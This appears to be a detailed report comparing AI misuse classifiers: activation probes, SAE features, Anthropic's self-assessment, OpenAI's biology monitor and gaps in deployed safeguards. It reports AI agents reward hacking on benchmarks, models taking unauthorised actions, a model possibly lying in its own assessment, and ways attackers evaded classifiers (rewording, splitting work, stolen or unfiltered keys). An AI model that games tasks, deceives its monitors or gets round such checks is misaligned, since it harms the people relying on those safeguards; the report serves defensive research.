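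The English result supports the explanation that involves Japanese. Other evidence on language is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues saw a feature fail when they translated a task into French, but in the bioweapons study the feature classifier did better on prompts in other languages and encodings, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. The SAEs' training data may explain the difference. Bricken and colleagues had added biology text to theirs, and Goodfire had added Japanese text. Chat data also improved the features at Google DeepMind. A company that wants to use features should therefore probably train the SAE on text like its own traffic, although at Google DeepMind the features still did worse than the plain probe after this training.

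Goodfire's Myra Deng attributed the result to noisy data, which is another possible explanation. Goodfire's tests with wrong labels support this, but Kantamneni and colleagues saw no meaningful advantage on average, even with many labels flipped. Smith and colleagues read those results slightly more favourably, and write that features had an advantage when a large share of the labels were wrong. The two studies also tested different kinds of noise, as Goodfire labelled one type of personal data as another, while Kantamneni and colleagues swapped positive and negative labels.

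Goodfire's list leaves out the choice of classifier. Goodfire used a random forest on features, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only logistic regression on theirs. A random forest can learn that a number matters only when some other feature is active, such as one for addresses. Earlier studies may have underestimated features by combining them with too simple a classifier. But Goodfire also used trees on raw activations, which may have exaggerated the features' advantage. Goodfire's result is good evidence that features helped with one filter, but nobody knows yet which of its many differences from earlier work was responsible.

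A few other studies also favour features. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) had little labelled data and did better with SAEs than with probes at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues consider such successes somewhat niche, because regular expressions are a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that features did better than plain probes on safety-related datasets after several changes to the usual method, but Kantamneni and colleagues note that those probes used only a single token.

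### Later choices and evidence from 2026

Goodfire itself used plain probes for its next prominent monitor. Its paper *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) concerns AI agents that cheat to get credit for a task, for example by copying a solution from memory instead of solving the problem. In September, Goodfire tested three open models on three benchmarks and found such cheating in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Goodfire says its activation probes catch cases that language models miss when they monitor an agent's written reasoning.

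Goodfire also looked for a direction in the activations that accompanies cheating. It used a method called difference in means:

w = (average activation on positive examples) − (average activation on negative examples)

If the average activations had only two entries and were (3, 1) for cheating and (1, 1) for honest work, subtracting them would give the direction (2, 0), and only the first entry would affect the score. This method needs labelled examples but no SAE. The examples came from simple synthetic code. Goodfire's choice suggests that even its own researchers did not see the Rakuten result as a reason to use features by default, though it does not show that features would have done worse.

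Some researchers now question whether they need an SAE to get readable parts. A language model already has neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to a token's activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons as detectors without training anything. They selected the neurons partly by looking at the passages that activated them most. In open models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

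This fits the earlier comparisons, since a method that finds concepts without labels rarely beats one that learns the target directly. Such a method may still be useful when a company has no labelled examples, such as when it wants to detect a new kind of misuse quickly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata proposes a working hypothesis that researchers can understand most neurons in large models directly, and that the evidence for hopelessly entangled concepts has been misread. If he is right, companies could get much of the readability of features without training an SAE or losing the information that an SAE discards.

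### Features for finding faults in the data

Features can be useful even if they do not improve a classifier's accuracy. The bioweapons study used them to find that a classifier treated requests for academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. Smith and colleagues found a similar problem in their data. One of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones was active on question marks. They then noticed that the harmless dataset contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison.

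The correction probably helped the plain probe too, because the probe could otherwise have learned the same accidental pattern. Its near-perfect score is therefore probably due in part to an SAE. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand.

Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in two datasets. The first tested whether human writing could be distinguished from ChatGPT's. A feature active mainly on punctuation did this with an AUROC of 0.82, so the researchers checked how the texts ended. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The second dataset was CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences did turn out to be ungrammatical.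 When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with about a quarter of the labels.

The researchers later found both faults with plain probes as well. For the AI texts, they ran a logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that its score was highest on punctuation. For CoLA, they looked at sentences where the plain probe disagreed with the label. Goodfire used the first method to check its cheating direction. One of the web texts that activated it most was about computers designed to do well on speed tests without being fast in general, which suggests that the direction corresponds to something broader than quirks of code.

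Results on CoLA also give some support to the idea that features are less affected by wrong labels. On sentences that appeared to have wrong labels, the single feature did best and the plain probe did worst. Their accuracy across all sentences was about the same, so the feature must have done somewhat worse on sentences with correct labels. A classifier with one input has little capacity to learn either the mistakes in its training data or the real patterns.

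Features still have two practical advantages over plain probes. Researchers can look up descriptions of many features on the website Neuronpedia, and an SAE splits a classifier's decision into several parts, whereas a plain probe gives them only one direction to examine. The descriptions can be wrong, though. One feature identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but it was automatically described as active on the names of researchers and authors.

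Engineers can get these benefits without deploying an SAE. Because the faults are in the data, Smith and colleagues suggest that engineers could examine the data with an SAE for a small open model and then train a plain probe on a larger model. The classifier that screens users' messages would then run without an SAE. Readability alone would therefore not have justified using one in Rakuten's live filter.

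### Turning activations into sentences

In 2026, Anthropic began using another method to make activations readable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original, so the text has to contain much of the same information. The rebuilt activations account for 60–80% of the variance. People can read the texts directly, whereas they have to work out what an SAE feature means from examples. But the texts can contain false details, such as the name of a king the prompt never mentions.

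Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The generated texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. As with SAE features, the method helped them find the fault, and they confirmed it by other means.

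By December, Anthropic was using tools that translate activations into text as the basis for some of its production monitors, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey's team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that the model's written reasoning does not reveal, which is a different task from screening users' requests for bioweapons. Screening all traffic this way would also take a lot of compute, because a model as large as the one being monitored has to write a text for each activation.

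Lindsey also describes a change in the team's priorities similar to the one at Google DeepMind. The team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts work together. It now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Whether a plain probe counts as interpretability

How much credit interpretability deserves for the deployed classifiers depends partly on whether the term includes probes. Goodfire counts standard probes among its "interpretability-based methods", and Anthropic presents its CBRN probe as building on its interpretability research. Both have good reason to, since researchers developed probes to study what networks represent, and a linear probe works only if the model represents the target at least roughly as a direction. Someone who knew nothing about a language model's internals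 would have little reason to expect a weighted sum of its activations to detect harmful intent.

An engineer can train a probe without learning anything about how the model works. The method is ordinary supervised classification with the model's activations as input. An operator who sees that a prompt scored 0.9 knows no more about the reason than if a text classifier had produced the score.

On a narrower definition, which requires splitting activations into parts that people can understand, only Rakuten's filter qualifies among the classifiers described in detail. But research on SAEs also contributed indirectly to plain probes. Smith and colleagues were looking for a use for SAE features and were surprised by how well the plain probe did. They concluded that developers could already use linear probes, which take little compute, to monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour.

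## Production misuse classifiers that do not read activations

A probe's low compute use matters most when the alternatives use much more. Two methods in production use much less compute than running a large text classifier on every conversation. Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations after each reply, and OpenAI sends only conversations about biology to its most capable monitor.

### How Claude assesses its own conversations

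Anthropic has used self-assessment since June 2026. As Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain, the system waits until Claude has finished a reply and then adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude answers with a compact assessment, which covers:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
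- the kind of harm
- a priority score for human review
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation

The user does not see this exchange, and it does not become part of the later conversation, according to a Chinese news report on the method, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

The method needs little computation because of the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed. The model needs these results to write each new token, so when the reply ends, the cache still holds the whole conversation. A separate classifier would have to process all of that text again. If the model processed n tokens for a turn, the instruction has i tokens and the assessment has o, the added computation is roughly

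added share = (i + o) / n

凤凰网 reports that Claude's assessment takes about ten tokens and adds less than 2% to the computation on live traffic. Long turns probably dominate that traffic, because a 50-token instruction and a 10-token assessment would add 1.2% to a turn of 5,000 tokens but 30% to one of 200. Ten tokens are hardly enough for several labels and a full sentence of explanation, so Claude may write the explanation only in some cases.

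The suffix probe in Anthropic's 2025 study also relied on an appended question, but in self-assessment the model goes on to write an answer.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. In the first, Claude learned to imitate example assessments that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had written using the full safety rules. The training loss counted only errors in the assessment, so Claude did not learn to imitate the harmful requests or the replies. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using the right format, correctly identifying harm and its category and subcategory, recording whether it had refused, and giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

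### Agreement with a stronger classifier

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two classifiers. If the stronger one missed a harmful conversation, the detection rates are the same whether or not self-assessment caught it. The stronger classifier may be the same model that wrote the training examples, in which case the test mainly measures how well Claude learned to imitate it. 凤凰网 lists dependence on the stronger model among the method's limits, because Claude can inherit that model's blind spots.

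With a false positive rate of 1%, single flags are too unreliable to act on. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of flags would be correct. Anthropic's system therefore groups flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team.

To illustrate how much this can help, suppose hypothetically that an account needs three flags in a day to trigger a review. If errors were independent, a harmless user with 20 conversations would reach three flags about 0.1% of the time, while a user with five harmful conversations would reach three about 93% of the time. The rule would fail for a company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day, because it would receive about 100 false flags. For such customers, Anthropic would have to rely on the priority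 scores or on the share of conversations flagged.

Reviews of this kind are harder when a customer's contract prevents Anthropic from retaining conversations. In November, the company opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a service for these customers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the service detects misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's cloud. It is unclear whether the service uses self-assessment.

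### Unfamiliar harms and larger models

Self-assessment seems to have its clearest advantage over probes on kinds of misuse that nobody has labelled yet. Anthropic's researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the assessment training and then tested Claude on the missing category. Recall hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80–90% or higher, according to 凤凰网. The article says probes can recognise only labels chosen in advance, but gives no figures for a probe on the same test.

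The contrast is plausible because a probe's weights come entirely from its labelled examples. A probe trained on pathogens is therefore unlikely to react to fraud, but Claude had learned what fraud is long before the assessment training. A fairer test would use a probe trained on many kinds of harm other than fraud, since it might learn a more general direction for harmful requests.

Larger models also did much better. In a test of four model sizes, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. The 96% is well above the 78% for Fable 5, so the two tests probably used different conversations or standards. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* argues more generally that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so more powerful models could find subtler problems. The trend with model size gives a company that serves only small models a reason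 to prefer another method.

An administrator can also add exceptions to the instruction, such as a note that a customer is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in a particular open-source system. Claude then accepts that work but still flags attacks on other targets. This would help with the central difficulty in cyber misuse, which is telling penetration testers from criminals. An ordinary probe can't use such a note, so an operator would have to ignore its flags for that customer or raise the threshold.

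### Misuse that other classifiers missed

Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In the largest case that 凤凰网 describes, Anthropic found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer and reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate "pig-butchering" scams, in which criminals gain a victim's trust before taking their money. It has also flagged attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, and cases where Claude took actions that the user had not authorised.

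None of these cases involves biological weapons or hacking, the subjects of Anthropic's known probes, so they are good evidence that a broad classifier finds things that narrow ones were never trained to find. They do not show that self-assessment would outperform the CBRN probe on CBRN content.

### Why Anthropic does not use it to block

When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks in real time, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to blocked attackers learning at once which request caused the block, so they can keep rewording it. Attackers get no such signal from background monitoring.

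Blocking would also be difficult in practice because the assessment starts only when the reply is complete, so the system would have to withhold the whole reply until then.

### Whether a deceived model can assess itself

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method is circular. If a prompt has persuaded Claude to help with something harmful, Claude then has to recognise that it should not have helped, with the manipulative prompt still in its context. O'Shei argues that small moderation models understand less but are isolated from whatever persuaded the main model. Probes on the main model share this weakness to some extent, as Cunningham and colleagues had warned.

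One reply is that answering a request and assessing it are different tasks. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* reports a "lack of metacognitive coherence" in frontier models, meaning that a model may answer a request that it would call harmful if asked. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer may therefore fail to change its assessment. The cases Anthropic found partly support this, although it is unclear how many involved a jailbreak. The weak result for live blocking suggests that determined attackers can often get past both the model's refusals and its assessment.

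Anthropic's main answer is that self-assessment supplements the other layers rather than replacing them. Zhang and colleagues also expect it to improve as models do. Greater capability would help with subtle misuse, but not with a model hiding its own behaviour. 凤凰网 notes that a model able to deceive users in its answers could also lie in its assessment.

### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI uses a cascade to screen for biological misuse. In the version it introduced for ChatGPT agent in 2025, a fast topic classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a language model called a reasoning monitor works through the case, then classifies the content and determines whether the user may see the answer.

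The first stage has an easier task than Anthropic's CBRN probe because it only has to recognise the subject. It sends both a question about photosynthesis and one about making a virus more infectious to the monitor. Polite wording is therefore less likely to make it miss a dangerous request, but a request disguised as something other than biology could still get past it. The system's compute use depends mainly on how much of the traffic concerns biology, since the monitor has to examine all of that traffic.

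The recall of the whole system is

recall = r_1 × r_2

where r_1 is the share of harmful cases that the first stage passes on and r_2 is the share of those that the monitor catches. If r_1 were 95% and r_2 were 90%, the system would catch 85.5%. A recall figure for the monitor alone therefore overstates what the two stages achieve together, unless the first stage misses nothing.

Press reports gave a recall of 98.7% for an early version of the monitor, which guarded OpenAI's April 2025 models o3 and o4-mini. The test did not account for attackers who try again after a block. If every attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 53 attempts. The figure is also too old to be a reliable guide to the safeguards on current models. OpenAI now places both GPT-6.2 models at its "High" threshold for biological and chemical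 capabilities and at "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) offers more recent evidence that OpenAI's system-level safeguards matter. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model with and without the biology classifiers on requests for help with evading screening. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused, while all versions with the full production safeguards refused every request, so the classifiers probably accounted for most of the refusals at first. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. These results come from a single benchmark and do not show how well the classifiers would withstand people trying to get past them.

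In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it also monitors all tool use by the deployed GPT-6 Astra for misaligned actions, "with significant compute cost". This monitoring targets the model's own behaviour rather than misuse by users, but it shows that a company may devote substantial compute to monitoring when it considers the risk serious enough.

### Statements by other companies

There is no firm evidence that OpenAI is among the companies that use probes against misuse in production. Tillman and Mossing's study of activation monitoring shows that OpenAI researchers have worked on the method, but not that the company has deployed it. A probe would suit the topic classifier in OpenAI's biology system, which has to be fast and examine everything, but the name "topic classifier" does not show whether it reads text or activations. In a 2025 statement on biology, OpenAI said it was withholding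 details that could help people get around its safeguards, so its silence about probes is weak evidence either way.

It is likewise unclear whether Microsoft, Meta or xAI use activation-based classifiers for biology, cyber misuse or personal data. The startup Goodfire has also published probes that detect AI agents cheating on their tasks, which is outside these three areas.

### Cost, delay, new categories and reasons

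The table compares the main methods. The percentages are shares of the guarded model's computation. They come from different models and kinds of traffic, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Added computation | When it can act | Adding a new category | Reason for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the guarded model | About 0.1% (assumed) | During the answer | Train another probe on labelled examples | A score only |
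| Anthropic's first CBRN text classifiers | 23.7% | During the answer | Retrain them or add another model | A score only |
| Anthropic's CBRN cascade with a probe | About 1% | During the answer | Retrain both stages | Two scores |
| Self-assessment | Under 2% | After the answer, with a nightly review of accounts | May need no new examples | A category and a short explanation |
| OpenAI's biology monitor | Depends on the share of traffic about biology | Before the user sees the answer | Add a topic classifier and new rules for the monitor | The monitor's written reasoning, if OpenAI keeps it |

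A probe costs less to run than self-assessment, but the saving is small in absolute terms, and self-assessment covers many more kinds of harm. The probe's stronger advantage is speed, because it can stop a dangerous answer before the user has read it. This matters most for CBRN content, where one complete answer could do lasting damage. A nightly review has more time to catch a scam that depends on thousands of messages.

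As with self-assessment, engineers can add a new category to a prompted language model by changing its instructions, but running a capable model on every exchange takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuned text classifiers such as DeBERTa can be much smaller.

A written explanation is easier for a reviewer to use than a probe's score or a list of SAE features. But it may not be the real reason for the flag. A language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, whereas a feature's contribution to a linear classifier's score can be calculated exactly.

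Companies can also use the slower methods to improve the faster ones. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. If self-assessment reveals a new kind of misuse, engineers can check the flagged conversations and use them as labelled examples to train a probe that stops later attempts while the model is still answering.

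## Coverage, field results and outside testing

A classifier's test results apply only to the traffic that reaches it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapons classifiers had been off for a large group of contractors for about eleven months. Published misuse cases and outside experts' attacks on these safeguards give some further evidence of how they work in practice, though little of it concerns probes specifically.

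### Eleven months of contractor traffic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed that the classifiers had not run on any conversations with people hired by Anthropic's vendors to talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. This gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, and that most of them could hold open-ended conversations. The vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor.

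The cause was a setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff. It switched off both blocking and the logging of flags, so reviewers had no record of what the classifiers would have caught.

*Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026) dates the discovery to April 2026, but what prompted it is unclear. In the same month, Anthropic learned that several contractors had exploited a flaw in a vendor's platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The key gave them about two weeks of access to models, including Mythos Preview, without the biology classifiers. Investigating the key may have led Anthropic to the larger gap, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) treats the two as separate incidents.

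Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check the messages people sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately test a model with harmful requests. Anthropic's staff read the remaining 62 closely and found no concerning misuse.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. The Next Web's description suggests that Sonnet 5 checked only what people wrote. If so, it could have missed a request split into harmless-looking pieces, as Anthropic's first CBRN classifiers had missed such requests. An attacker hired as a red-teamer could also have gone unnoticed, because their conversations would have looked like ordinary tests.

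Anthropic also argues that someone building a biological weapon would need help over weeks or months, not a few exchanges. But the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so limited access would have stopped almost no one. The argument mainly makes the review more credible, because a long project would have left many conversations for Sonnet 5 to flag.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as very low, without considering the contractor platforms. It has now changed that rating to low, and writes that the discovery makes other unknown problems more likely. The blogger thezvi (2026) shares this concern in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that if someone claims to have got around the classifiers, there is a good chance they found a route where no classifier was running.

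It is unclear whether the missing classifiers included probes. Anthropic's CBRN system had no probe when the gap began and probably did not use one for blocking until early 2026, so a probe could have been part of the missing protection for a few months at most. The setting disabled blocking regardless of the type of classifier.

### Recall over a whole service

To estimate how much misuse a classifier catches across a service, one has to include the traffic it never sees. If s_i is the share of harmful requests that arrive by route i, and r_i is the classifier's recall on that route, then

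overall recall = Σ_i s_i r_i

where r_i is zero on any route without the classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives, but 20% of all harmful requests arrive by a route it does not cover. Overall recall is then 76%. Improving the classifier until it catches 99% would raise this only to 79%, while covering the missing route would raise it to 95%. The uncovered share would also grow if attackers learned about the gap.

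Such a gap doesn't show up in the classifier's test results, and it may even make the overall flag rate look better, because uncovered traffic produces no flags. But an engineer could notice it by looking at each route separately. At a flag rate of 0.05%, as in the shadow deployment of Anthropic's newer CBRN system, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, whereas the contractor platforms recorded none.

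A blog post, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), suggests two remedies. Engineers could regularly send known harmful examples through each route to check that the classifier reacts, and they could keep logging when someone switches off blocking. Both would work equally well for probes and text classifiers. The first would have revealed this gap within days if the engineers had included the contractor platforms, but the February Risk Report shows that Anthropic was not thinking of those platforms as a risk.

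### Deliberate exemptions

Anthropic exempts some users from its real-time classifiers. It announced both the classifiers and the exemptions in a May 2025 safeguards report. By February 2026, it had allowed a large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions and had exempted a few hundred other users. People with US security clearances could also use Claude without these classifiers on isolated government networks. Since November 2025, Anthropic has given large organisations exemptions for individual employees who need them, rather than for the whole organisation.

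These exemptions spare biologists false alarms, but they make an exempt user's API key especially valuable to an attacker. Anthropic therefore pays outside firms to watch criminal markets for leaked keys.

Anthropic's less capable models also had weaker protection. In February, the company did not list real-time classifiers among the standard safeguards for models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, because it considered these models much less useful for building weapons.

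The 2025 plan also included more powerful classifiers that would search for jailbreaks after a conversation ended. If Anthropic had run these on the contractor platforms, it would have had a second chance to notice the gap. But it gave the classifiers lower priority because it had not found their results useful enough to act on. It has since returned to using self-assessment to check conversations after they end.

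Of the four deployments, Rakuten's filter has the broadest stated coverage, which was all user queries as of February. Google has not named the products its probes cover.

### Cyberattacks that Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cyber cases show that attackers had often done serious damage before Anthropic stopped them:

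- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.
- Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.
- A Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations and stole students' personal data from an education company. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a single month.

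Anthropic credits its Threat Intelligence team with finding these operations but does not say whether a probe, a text classifier or something else first flagged them. It banned accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

Some of the activity in these cases may have involved models without probes, because the attackers used various Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and Anthropic announced its cyber probes only in February 2026. Much of the activity also consisted of work that looks ordinary on its own, such as searching through stolen files or writing software to manage accounts. These factors may explain why the cases seem to conflict with the benchmark results for Claude Opus 4.8, where the default safeguards stopped nearly all exploit development.

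Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and says their safeguards greatly limit harmful work. This is weak evidence that the safeguards deter attackers, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared only in June, the Mythos models had restricted access, and Anthropic cannot count attacks it failed to detect. Anthropic's report also presents a selection of notable cases, so nobody can use it to calculate recall.

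### Stolen keys and divided work

Several of the attackers used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on such keys and mixed the attack traffic with the owners' normal use. Stolen keys make it harder to judge an account by its history, and a ban would affect the customer as well as the thief. Probes have an advantage here because they classify an exchange by its content, regardless of who sent it. They lose this advantage if the stolen key belongs to a customer with an exemption.

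Attackers can also divide a project so that no single exchange looks harmful. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for weapons and spread the work over many sessions. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic has since added classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. It is not known to use probes for conventional weapons, but the same tactic could work against a cyber probe that scores one exchange at a time.

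According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks from compromised accounts or keys only by reviewing many requests over time, which is one reason the company wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. These cases support combining probes with later reviews of whole accounts more than they support making probes more accurate on single exchanges.

### Biological cases

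The biological cases are harder to assess because the same work can have legitimate uses. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked one request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, but Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines and treatments. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) describes the people blocked in the biological cases as scientists.

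The applicant was still looking for funding, so the block came at an early stage, unlike in the cyber cases. Anthropic says its systems blocked the request, so a real-time classifier may have been responsible, either a text classifier or the cascade with a probe, depending on the model. It is debatable whether the block was a correct detection or a false alarm. Researchers can label a test prompt by fixed rules, but in live use even experts may disagree about what a scientist intended, so recall is hard to define as well as to measure.

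Safeguards on older models were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known bioweapons. A classifier trained for that purpose may let advanced research through and still work as intended. Anthropic says it can no longer rule out that its current models meaningfully help skilled users with dangerous research, which is why Fable 5's biology classifiers are much broader.

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have publicly credited a probe with detecting misuse, though Anthropic has named several cases that self-assessment uncovered. Probes could still be catching misuse that companies don't report. If a probe stops an answer partway through, there may be little left to investigate, and a company may not want to tell attackers which safeguard caught them.

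### Tests by outside experts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to be the most effective outside tester of Anthropic's safeguards. After reading the August Risk Report, thezvi concluded that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. Those channels include the bug bounty programme, which had averaged more than 100 active participants a month by February 2026 and offered up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. That assessment is a further sign that the bounty results understate what the best attackers could do.

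It is unclear how many jailbreaks the institute found or which versions of the classifiers it attacked, so its success does not show whether the probe made the system harder to break. Participants in the bug bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public depends on Anthropic for the results. Anthropic is trying to improve its own testing until it finds more potential jailbreaks than all the programme's participants together.

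The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested Anthropic's classifiers. In September 2025, before it published the system with a probe, Anthropic reported that AISI and CAISI had found weaknesses in earlier versions, and that one universal jailbreak had led it to redesign part of its safeguards. There appear to be no published results from CAISI or from FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, on a version with a probe.

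Many outside tests are not meant to measure classifiers. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models, including Claude Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. These results show why a developer might want cyber classifiers, but AISI would have to repeat the challenge with the classifiers switched on to measure how well they work.

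Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its generally released models have classifiers on their inputs and outputs, while some outside organisations test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It has asked those organisations to follow certain security practices. Testing with reduced safeguards lets them measure what a model can do, but they learn little about the version that customers get.

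No one outside Anthropic has formally reviewed its account of the contractor gap. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an external review of the Risk Report but had not done so when the report was published, according to thezvi.

### The public record for each deployment

Companies have published far more about their offline tests than about live performance. The table shows what is publicly known about the four deployments.

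| | Anthropic, CBRN | Google DeepMind, cyber misuse | Anthropic, cyber misuse | Rakuten, personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of use | Shadow deployment in December 2025, probably live blocking since early 2026 | Live in user-facing Gemini; action after a flag not disclosed | Live blocking; monitoring only on Mythos Preview | Live filtering as of February 2026 |
| Model whose activations the classifier reads | Claude Sonnet 4.5; others not disclosed | Gemini 2.5 Flash in tests; live models not disclosed | Several Claude models since Opus 4.6; full list not disclosed | Llama 3.1 8B, as a sidecar |
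| Strongest baseline | Text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not disclosed | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
| Result against the baseline | Probe alone missed slightly more attacks; the two together missed fewer | Selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, against 2.04% | Not disclosed | Equal recall on exact matches, lower on partial matches |
| Live error rate | Not disclosed; flag rate of 0.05% in shadow deployment | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
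| Outside test | Paid testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | Not disclosed | Public programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5; results not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Source of the information | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Anthropic and press reports | Goodfire, partly with Rakuten co-authors |
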